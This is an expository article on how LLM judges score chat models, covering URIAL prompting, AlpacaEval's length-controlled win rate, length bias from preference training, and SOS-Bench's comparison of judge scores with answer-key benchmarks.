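Lake and colleagues changed the questions but kept the scoring form, and used a later version of GPT-4 as the judge. In the original test, the prompted Llama-2-7B had scored slightly higher than its chat version on helpfulness and within 0.1 points of it on clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. On 434 short questions about controversial topics, the chat model led on all five, including by 4.78 to 4.00 on helpfulness and 4.48 to 3.18 on depth. Its answers were twice as long as the prompted model's, but only about a quarter longer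 in the original test, which may explain some of the gap. Even when the judge stays in the GPT-4 family, therefore, changing the questions can change which model scores higher, and changing the scoring form can change the size of the gap.

The prompt had also changed. The version that Zhao and colleagues print has no example of a refusal. Its examples cover renewable energy, a mathematics word problem and how to deep-fry a turkey, and its instructions mention mathematics and coding. If anything, these changes should have helped on MT-Bench.

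### Decoding settings

A model produces a probability for every possible next token, and decoding settings control how the program picks one. Temperature sets how random the choice is. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero for all models but applied a repetition penalty only to the base models, which otherwise tend to repeat themselves.

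Zhao and colleagues found that much of URIAL's score came from these decoding settings. At temperature zero and with a repetition penalty, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench with no examples at all. Adding URIAL raised the score only to 7.00. The tuned model scored about the same whatever the settings, while the base model's answers got much worse at high temperatures. One benefit of tuning is therefore robustness to decoding settings, which a test at one favourable setting cannot detect.

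The settings were nearly the same in both scorings, so they don't explain why the verdict changed. But they make it hard to attribute URIAL's success to its three examples, at least on MT-Bench. The examples mattered more on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with GPT-4-Turbo's. The same base model's length-adjusted win rate there was 2.9% without the examples and 8.2% with URIAL.

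### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether examples work better in a prompt or as SFT data. The examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods had almost the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which SFT scored higher. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting's best result. On the second turn, SFT was clearly better, and adding more single-turn examples to the prompt lowered the score.

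The examples seem to contribute largely a style of answering. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 when the prompt contained URIAL's three answers without their questions, and 6.99 with the questions included. When each question came with an answer to a different kind of question, the score fell to 4.13.

Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding many. Zhao and colleagues searched 100 candidates for the examples that most improved the MT-Bench score. Adding three of them to URIAL's prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27. However, they chose the examples using the same questions they tested on.

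## AlpacaEval: how the ranking changes when answer length is controlled

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of one fixed opponent. It is quick and cheap, and by March 2024 its leaderboard covered more than 120 models. But the judge favoured longer answers, and a model's win rate could change by dozens of percentage points depending on whether its prompt asked for detail or brevity. In 2024 the developers added a correction that estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. GPT-4 and Claude rose in the corrected ranking, while several open models with preference optimisation fell. The AlpacaEval scores for URIAL above include this correction.

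### How AlpacaEval scores a model

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five existing collections and include questions used to test Vicuna and Koala. In the first version, from 2023, GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of Davinci-003. The win rates were 71.8% for Guanaco-65B, 70.4% for Vicuna-13B and 86.1% for ChatGPT. By this measure, the two lightly tuned models, Guanaco and Vicuna, clearly beat one RLHF model, Davinci-003, and clearly trailed another, ChatGPT.

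AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the candidate's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A run costs less than 10 dollars and takes under three minutes.

Since the judge is also the opponent, a preference for its own answers could distort the scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the rankings of five models under three judges: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. Some win rates differed by more than 10 points between judges. For example, Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. But all three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

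The AlpacaEval team also compared the original GPT-4 judge with crowd workers on about 650 pairs of answers, each judged by four workers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the workers 69.2% of the time, and a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2%. But across nine models, the rule's ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the crowd workers' ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's.

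When one answer was clearly longer, GPT-4 preferred it 68% of the time and the crowd workers 64%. AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length because people seemed to share the judge's preference. They later suspected that the workers' preference came partly from how the team had collected the judgments. By then it was also clear that model developers could exploit the judge's preference to climb the leaderboard.

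Dubois and colleagues measured how easily answer length could change a model's score by adding one sentence to the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, compared with its own ordinary answers, scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, scored 24.4% when told to give detail, which was higher than GPT-4 Turbo's score when told to be concise.

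### The length correction

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's existing verdicts. It predicts the probability that the judge prefers candidate *m* to opponent *b* on prompt *x*:

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

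The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, with zero corresponding to 50%.

- The model term is the difference in general quality between the two models, apart from the effects of length and of the particular prompt.
- The length term depends on the difference between the lengths of the two answers, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation *s*. The coefficient $\phi$ describes how strongly length affects the verdicts for this candidate.
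- The instruction term allows for prompts that the opponent finds unusually easy or hard. Here $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the $\psi$ values describe how much that difficulty matters for each model. If the opponent is especially good at coding, for example, this term can account for a candidate's losses on coding prompts.

The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1. The feature equals 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer. The first extra paragraph can therefore matter much more than the tenth.

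To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit all three terms, set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the prompts:

$$\text{corrected win rate}=100\times\text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Setting the length term to zero gives the regression's prediction for two answers of equal length, because the term is a tanh of the length difference and tanh(0) is 0. If the regression left length out from the start, the model term would absorb its effect.

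Here is an invented example without the instruction term. Suppose that the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The predicted win rate before correction is

$$\sigma(-0.4+0.8\times 0.76)=\sigma(0.21)\approx 55\%$$

and the corrected win rate is

$$\sigma(-0.4)\approx 40\%$$

The candidate appears to beat the opponent, but it would lose if both wrote equally long answers. Its uncorrected win rate would be 59% if its answers were two standard deviations longer, and could not exceed 60% at any length.

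Corrected scores still behave like win rates. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping candidate and opponent turns 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. This way, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

### What the correction changed

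Each cell in the table gives the original win rate followed by the corrected one, in percent.

| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
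| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

The range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores shrank from 41 points to 10, and even its concise answers now outscored every other model in the table. On average, the spread between the three versions fell from 25% of a model's score to 10%. The correction worked less well for some models, such as Claude 2.1, which still gained 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, compared with 15 before. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, because a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

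The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The original correlation left little room for improvement, and the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also be influenced by length and formatting, and the platform later introduced its own correction for both.

Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. One averages the candidate's win rates on prompts where it wrote more and prompts where it wrote less. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Both reduced the effect of telling a model to be concise or detailed, but less than the regression did, and their correlations with Chatbot Arena were 0.95 and 0.96.

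The regression created a new way to cheat. A developer could keep a model's answers only where they were much better than the opponent's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on entries that hadn't been manipulated.

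### Preference training and long answers

The table shows how some models moved in the ranking. The GPT-4 Turbo answers they competed against averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average answer (characters) | Original win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
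| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Before the length correction, the Snorkel model, built on a 7-billion-parameter base, had more than twice the win rate of the June 2023 GPT-4, but afterwards the two were level. The developers of the three open models near the top used PairRM, a small model that ranks answers by predicted preference, in training or to pick the best of several answers.

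Dubois and colleagues report that the biggest losses of rank were among open models trained with RLHF, and suggest that these models had exploited the judge's length bias. GPT-4 and Claude were also trained with RLHF, but they wrote shorter answers and rose. So the bias helped models that preference training had made wordy, rather than RLHF models in general. Guanaco-13B, which had no preference optimisation, fell 12 places, the largest drop they list. However, it lost only half a point, and scores near the bottom of the leaderboard are so close that a tiny change can move a model many places.

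In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied why preference training can make answers longer. They applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models using three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on Stack Exchange, and pairs generated by a language model (RLCD). They then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward model's scores had improved within each group.

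They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the words altogether:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length *L*, which ranges from 120 to 250 tokens depending on the data. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset.

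| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT with the usual reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT when picking the longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

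Rewarding length alone worked about as well as RLHF with a reward model, so on these datasets a win over an SFT model is weak evidence that the reward model had learned much about quality. But the judge's preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard RLHF model's, and its win rate was almost the same. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text but a lower win rate.

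Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model helps to explain this. Repetitive padding would drift a long way, so the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty may be to write a more descriptive answer. When they removed the penalty, the length-only models wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of the comparisons.

"A Long Way to Go" traced most of the length bias to the reward models. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the Stack Exchange data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred produced a model that wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat the standard RLHF model 57% of the time. Balancing failed on WebGPT and left a strong length bias on RLCD, but the Stack Exchange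 result shows that preference training can help without making answers longer.

### Training on the 1,000 longest answers

Light tuning can also benefit from long answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also compared URIAL with SFT, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 answers. They used 1,030 prompts from five test sets to compare this model with the same base model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples.

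| Opponent's training data | GPT-4: win / tie / loss (%) | PaLM 2: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 46 / 25 / 28 | 47 / 27 / 26 |
| Alpaca's 1,000 best-rated examples | 68 / 17 / 16 | 72 / 21 / 7 |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 72 / 12 / 15 | 78 / 15 / 7 |

GPT-3.5 had chosen the "best-rated" examples by scoring Alpaca's answers from 1 to 5. It gave most of the longest answers a score of only 3.5, yet models trained on them did better than models trained on the best-rated examples. The advantage over LIMA did not hold for every base model. With Llama-2-13B, the model trained on LIMA's data won 44% to 36% in GPT-4's judgment.

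Length bias can't explain why the model trained on long answers beat LIMA on Llama-2-7B, since the two models' answers were almost equally long. It could more plausibly explain the win over the model trained on all of Alpaca, whose answers were less than half as long. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B models by asking the full-Alpaca model to write several paragraphs, which made its answers slightly longer than the other model's. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on long answers, by 56% to 23%. Without that instruction the result was 79% to 10%, so equalising the lengths cut the lead by about half.

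In a separate study with Llama-2-7B, people who were told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgments. This suggests that training on long examples made the model's answers better as well as longer.

Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 answers, with suggestions such as adding detail or bullet points. In AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates not corrected for length, the model trained on the rewritten answers overtook Meta's RLHF version of the same base model.

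| Training applied to Llama-2-7B | Win rate | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on LIMA's 1,000 examples | 2.7% | 1,360 |
| SFT on Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 3.2% | 1,810 |
| SFT on the same 1,000, rewritten | 6.0% | 1,732 |
| The same, with random noise added during training | 7.9% | 1,801 |
| Meta's SFT and RLHF (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 5.0% | 1,479 |
| SFT and DPO (Tülu-2-DPO-7B) | 8.2% | 1,663 |

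The model trained on rewritten data leads Meta's RLHF model by one percentage point, equivalent to about eight of the 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is such a strong opponent for these small models that their scores fall in a narrow range. The rewriting also makes the model partly an imitation of GPT-3.5, which is itself an RLHF model. The model's answers were 17% longer than those of Meta's model, which may have helped. But when the researchers let their best model write longer answers, the average length rose by more than a third and the win rate stayed at about 7.8%.

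Answer keys gave a different ranking. Zhao and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, TruthfulQA, a science exam (ARC) and a common-sense test (Winogrande).

| Llama-2-7B after SFT on | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 46.6% | 39.0% | 53.1% |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 47.0% | 40.3% | 53.3% |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 45.7% | 44.2% | 54.1% |
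| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 46.7% | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest, rewritten | 46.8% | 49.6% | 56.4% |

LIMA's data did better on average than Alpaca's longest answers, although both LLM judges had preferred the model trained on the longest answers. The rewritten data did best both with the judges and on the tests with answer keys. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT can improve factual performance, and suggest that it teaches the model to follow the right steps in a task. But most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, and scores on MMLU, the broadest knowledge test of the four, barely moved. The researchers left out GSM8K, a mathematics test, because none of the models could solve its problems, so the results don't show whether the method helps with mathematics.

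### Objections to the correction

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that separated an answer's general desirability from the amount of information in it, and found that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. If so, a correction for length also removes credit for useful content. The paper also cites evidence that GPT-4 prefers long answers even when they are wrong, so some correction still seems justified. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. That is reasonable for someone comparing models on quality at a given length, but less so for a user who wants a thorough answer.

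*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) objects that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model has given both longer and shorter answers than its opponent. The regression needs both to estimate how length affects the model's win rate.

The correction can go wrong, as in the invented example above, when all of a model's answers are much longer than the opponent's, because the length feature is then close to 1 on every prompt. A model term of −0.4 with a length coefficient of 0.8 then predicts a win rate of 60%, and so does a model term of 0.4 with a length coefficient of zero. Both fit the verdicts equally well, but the corrected win rate is 40% in the first case and 60% in the second. The penalty that guards against cheating favours small length coefficients, so it pulls the estimate away from the first case. Models that always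 write much less than the opponent have the same problem in reverse. These probably include some lightly tuned models, since Alpaca-7B's answers averaged 396 characters.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues flag one of their own results as suspicious. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose by 7.0 points, but its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, rose by at most 2.5. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same training produced a gain of up to 5.1 points on a later set of MixEval-Hard questions.

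The correction also leaves other style effects in place. The original AlpacaEval judge preferred an answer with a list to one without 69% of the time, while crowd workers did so 61% of the time. The gap was wider in Soumik's test of five newer judges. Four of them chose the formatted version of a text 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include extra terms for features such as lists. Those terms would not fix every weakness of an LLM judge. For example, a fixed reply unrelated to the question has scored highly on AlpacaEval.

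### Length bias in newer judges

The size and even the direction of length bias depend on the judge. In 2026, Soumik had five judges compare 50 short answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that elaborated but added no new facts. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The last column shows the correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench answers, as measured in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

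| Judge | Preference for padded answers | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

In Soumik's test, the Llama and Gemini judges clearly favoured padding, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards brevity. Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of only six in 50 pairs, so it could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may have made the two Gemini judges more likely to favour it. In a second test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges, including Claude, preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they favoured longer answers when the extra length added real content.

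Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between answer length and verdict in any of the 21 judges they tested, including these five. The two studies measure different things, because Soumik's pairs differed in little except length, while the MT-Bench answers came from different models and also differed in quality. Those quality differences can hide a modest bias. Still, correlations this close to zero are surprising, because better models often write fuller answers, so even an unbiased judge should choose the longer one somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions.

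In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran a test similar to the repetition test that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed in 2023, adding the same harmless filler text to answers. This swayed stronger judges less, but still had some effect. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models.

AlpacaEval's length correction is fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, so it has to be fitted again for each new judge. If a judge prefers brevity, the length coefficient would be negative, and setting it to zero would raise the scores of wordy models instead of lowering them. A lightly tuned model with short answers could lose to a wordy RLHF model when Llama 3.3 is the judge but draw with it when GPT-4o is.

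## SOS-Bench: one base model scored by an LLM judge and by answer keys

AlpacaEval's correction deals with length, but a judge can also reward tone and layout. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (*Style Outweighs Substance*, 2024) scored many tuned versions of one base model, Llama-3-8B, with both an LLM judge and tests with known answers to see whether the two agreed on progress. When they added DPO to three SFT models, the judge's score rose and the knowledge score fell for all three.

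### The judge and the answer keys

The judge is GPT-4 Turbo, with the setup from Arena-Hard-Auto (Arena-Hard), a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from the voting site Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the judge first writes its own answer. It then compares the model's answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, looks for mistakes, and picks one of five verdicts: a strong or slight preference for either answer, or a tie. It sees every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

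A Bradley-Terry fit turns these into a win rate. It counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one, and a tie as half a win for each side. In an invented example, a model gets 100 strong wins, 250 slight wins, 100 ties, 250 slight losses and 300 strong losses. Its score is

$$\frac{3\times100+250+0.5\times100}{3\times100+250+100+250+3\times300}=\frac{600}{1800}\approx 33\%$$

If every win counted equally, the score would be 40%. Anything that turns slight preferences into strong ones, such as an error or an irritating tone, can therefore move the score a lot. *JudgeArena* (2026) summarises a later version that has 750 prompts and newer opponents, and adjusts for length and formatting. Feuer and colleagues used the original version without that adjustment.

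For the answer keys, they combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), with 152,380 questions in three groups.

| Group | Questions | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (12,000), Big-Bench Hard (6,750) |
| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval (540), part of LiveBench (200) |
| Safety | 129,090 | BBQ (58,500), SaladBench (30,400) |

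The group names only loosely describe what the groups test. "World knowledge" includes mathematics, coding and reasoning, and almost half of the safety questions come from BBQ, a test of social bias. One smaller safety test counts wrong answers about hazardous subjects in a model's favor, so a model can raise its safety score slightly by losing knowledge.

Feuer and colleagues treat the three groups as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The match is weakest for honesty, because a model can know a fact and still mislead people about it, or know very little and admit it. A lower score in the honesty group means that a model got fewer questions right, which doesn't show that it is less honest.

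### SFT alone and SFT plus DPO

The three SFT models were trained on the Tulu, Magpie and UltraChat datasets. Feuer and colleagues compared each model with a version trained further with DPO on about 60,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each cell in the table gives the score after SFT, then after DPO.

| SFT data (examples) | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
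|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (330,000) | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie (450,000) | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat (200,000) | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

This is a better-controlled comparison than LIMA against Davinci-003, because the base model and the SFT data are the same on both sides. But none of these models is lightly tuned, since the smallest SFT set is 200 times the size of LIMA's.

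With the LLM judge, preference training nearly tripled Tulu's score, more than doubled Magpie's and raised UltraChat's by half. Magpie with DPO even ranked above a version of GPT-4, though it has only 8 billion parameters.

Based on the knowledge tests alone, DPO would not be worth using. All three models lost between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of about half a point. Magpie's loss is about 8% of its score. The safety tests support DPO for Magpie, which gained 5.0 points, but show little benefit for the other two. The instruction-following tests are inconclusive because they have only 740 prompts and the changes are smaller than the margins of error.

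Which model is best also depends on whether it is scored by the LLM judge or by the answer keys. Tulu without DPO has the lowest Arena-Hard score of the six models, but the highest score for knowledge and the second highest for both instruction following and safety.

The margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. When Feuer and colleagues compared some of their own models with other groups' models trained on the same data, the two UltraChat models averaged 18.5 and 14.1 on LiveBench. That gap is larger than any of the knowledge losses after DPO, although it is on a different scale. Knowledge scores fell in all three pairs, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but three pairs is a small sample.

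The UltraChat row is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the SFT model an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 instead of 9.2, and the DPO model a safety score of 46.8 instead of 48.5. If 46.8 is correct, DPO slightly lowered the UltraChat model's safety score.

On UltraChat, four other preference methods also raised the Arena-Hard score, but none improved all three groups of answer-key scores. IPO had the highest judge score but the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. Preference training does not always reduce knowledge, however. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one stage, slightly raised the knowledge and instruction-following scores but cut safety by 4.8 points.

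Feuer and colleagues looked for the same disagreement among eight leading models on public leaderboards. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena scores, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of answer-key tests. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, though, a correlation of 0.40 is consistent with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.9.

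### Wrong, short and sarcastic answers

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring model, Magpie with DPO, and made them worse in one way at a time. For one version, they changed one salient fact in each answer themselves. For the others, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge because it was cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo.

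| Change to every answer | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score. A model that started at 40 would fall to about 35 with the wrong facts, to 15 with the short answers and to less than 2 with the sarcastic ones. The prompts and the opponent's answers stayed the same, so the changes must have caused the falls, apart from some noise in the judge's verdicts.

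But the changes were not equally large. In the paper's example, a user asks for a chatbot that can answer questions from spreadsheets and PDF files, and the model replies with a long plan. The wrong version changes only one line, which now tells the user to make sure the data is formatted inconsistently. The sarcastic version mocks the user in nearly every line and replaces some of the explanations with jokes. Many people would probably also prefer the plan with one bad line.

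The shortened answers lost content as well as polish, because the rewriting instructions included removing helpful tips and code comments. Feuer and colleagues did not have people rate the altered answers. The experiment therefore shows that this judge penalises a rude tone far more than a single factual error, but it does not show how far the judge differs from human judgment.

The judge's instructions may have affected the result too. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's standard instructions with their own, telling the judge not to write its own answer first, a step that might have helped it notice the wrong facts. They also asked for a friendly tone, which gave the judge a reason to mark down sarcasm, but not to treat it as much worse than a false statement. They told the judge to value conciseness and not to favour longer answers, but the short answers still lost 63%.

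Trying to make answers look impressive can also lower their score. In a separate test, Feuer and colleagues added genuine references to a model's answers, and the score fell by almost half. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the references unnecessary.

### The correlation between style and the overall score

Under the new instructions, the judge compared the answers on five criteria before giving its overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues gave these instructions to four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and calculated how closely the score on each criterion tracked the overall score across models.

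| Criterion | Average correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The SOS-Bench paper concludes that LLM judges put style ahead of facts and safety. But each judge gave all of its verdicts in one reply, so its overall impression could have influenced its verdict on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect.

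The definition of style makes this explanation more plausible. The instructions asked for varied vocabulary and told the judge to mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The example answer from Magpie with DPO opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists and ends by wishing the user good luck. Answers like this should have done badly on style under this definition, but the model came top. Repetitive wording directly violates the definition, yet it lowered the score by only 8%. The judge's style score was probably close to a second overall score.

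A factor analysis (a method for finding what a set of scores have in common) of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments also suggests that the judge hardly separates the criteria. Correctness, completeness and style were all about equally tied to a single underlying factor. But the models ranged from GPT-4 to one with only 125 million parameters. Across such a wide range, better models tend to be better at nearly everything, which raises most correlations.

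In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had the judge score correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs to test whether judging everything in one reply made a difference. The scores changed considerably, but the models stayed in much the same order, so the single reply doesn't explain the ranking, though it could still explain part of the near-perfect correlation. A halo effect can also survive separate runs, because a judge that favors an answer may rate it highly on any criterion. The altered answers are therefore better evidence of style bias than the correlation is.

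The 2025 study also measured how much of the variation in individual overall verdicts the five criteria explained. They left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and between 71% and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller open reasoning model. (The DeepSeek figure may be too high, because more than a tenth of its criterion scores were missing.) When the researchers combined GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into one rating per model, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings.

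*When Judgment Becomes Noise* concludes that such ratings make a judge look more consistent than it is. This is a fair warning about individual verdicts, but averaging over hundreds of prompts is a legitimate way to cancel random errors. Averaging can't cancel a bias that shifts all the verdicts in the same direction, such as a preference for a certain tone.

### Changing the judge or its instructions

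Most of the results from Feuer and colleagues come from one benchmark, and they caution against assuming every LLM judge has the same biases. When they varied Arena-Hard's design with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the choice of opponent and the wording of the instructions mattered most. Replacing the questions with ones from online forums such as AskHistorians barely changed the ranking, which suggests that the qualities the judge scores highly depend little on the subject.

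In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested the newer version of Arena-Hard by keeping two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and changing only the judging. Rerunning GPT-4.1 as the judge with the same instructions changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out.

Yorke also told the judge to put factual and technical accuracy first, even when the other answer was more helpful. This changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, 6.7 points more than the average change between repeat runs of the two set-ups, but the total moved by only half a point. The result gives no sign that the instruction changes which model wins overall. It doesn't show that such an instruction is useless, because the two models may have been about equally accurate.

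Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the total by only 0.2 points, though 38.3% of the outcomes changed. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the total by 4.0 points. UltraChat's 4.6-point gain from DPO is about as large as that drop, while Magpie's 22.8-point gain is much larger. This comparison is rough because Yorke used a different scoring scale and two stronger models.

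### More SFT data

Feuer and colleagues also challenge the claim that 1,000 examples are enough. They compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained on SFT sets of different sizes, and found that a set's size and the variety of its prompts predicted answer-key scores better than its developers' method of selecting examples did. More data went with higher scores in all three groups, especially instruction following, but not on Arena-Hard. Adding models built on Mistral-7B weakened the correlations, but the trends remained.

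The exception helps reconcile this finding with LIMA, which found no benefit from more data when it used ChatGPT's ratings. As with Vicuna-7B, a small dataset may be enough to earn good ratings from an LLM judge even when a larger one would improve the model's accuracy.

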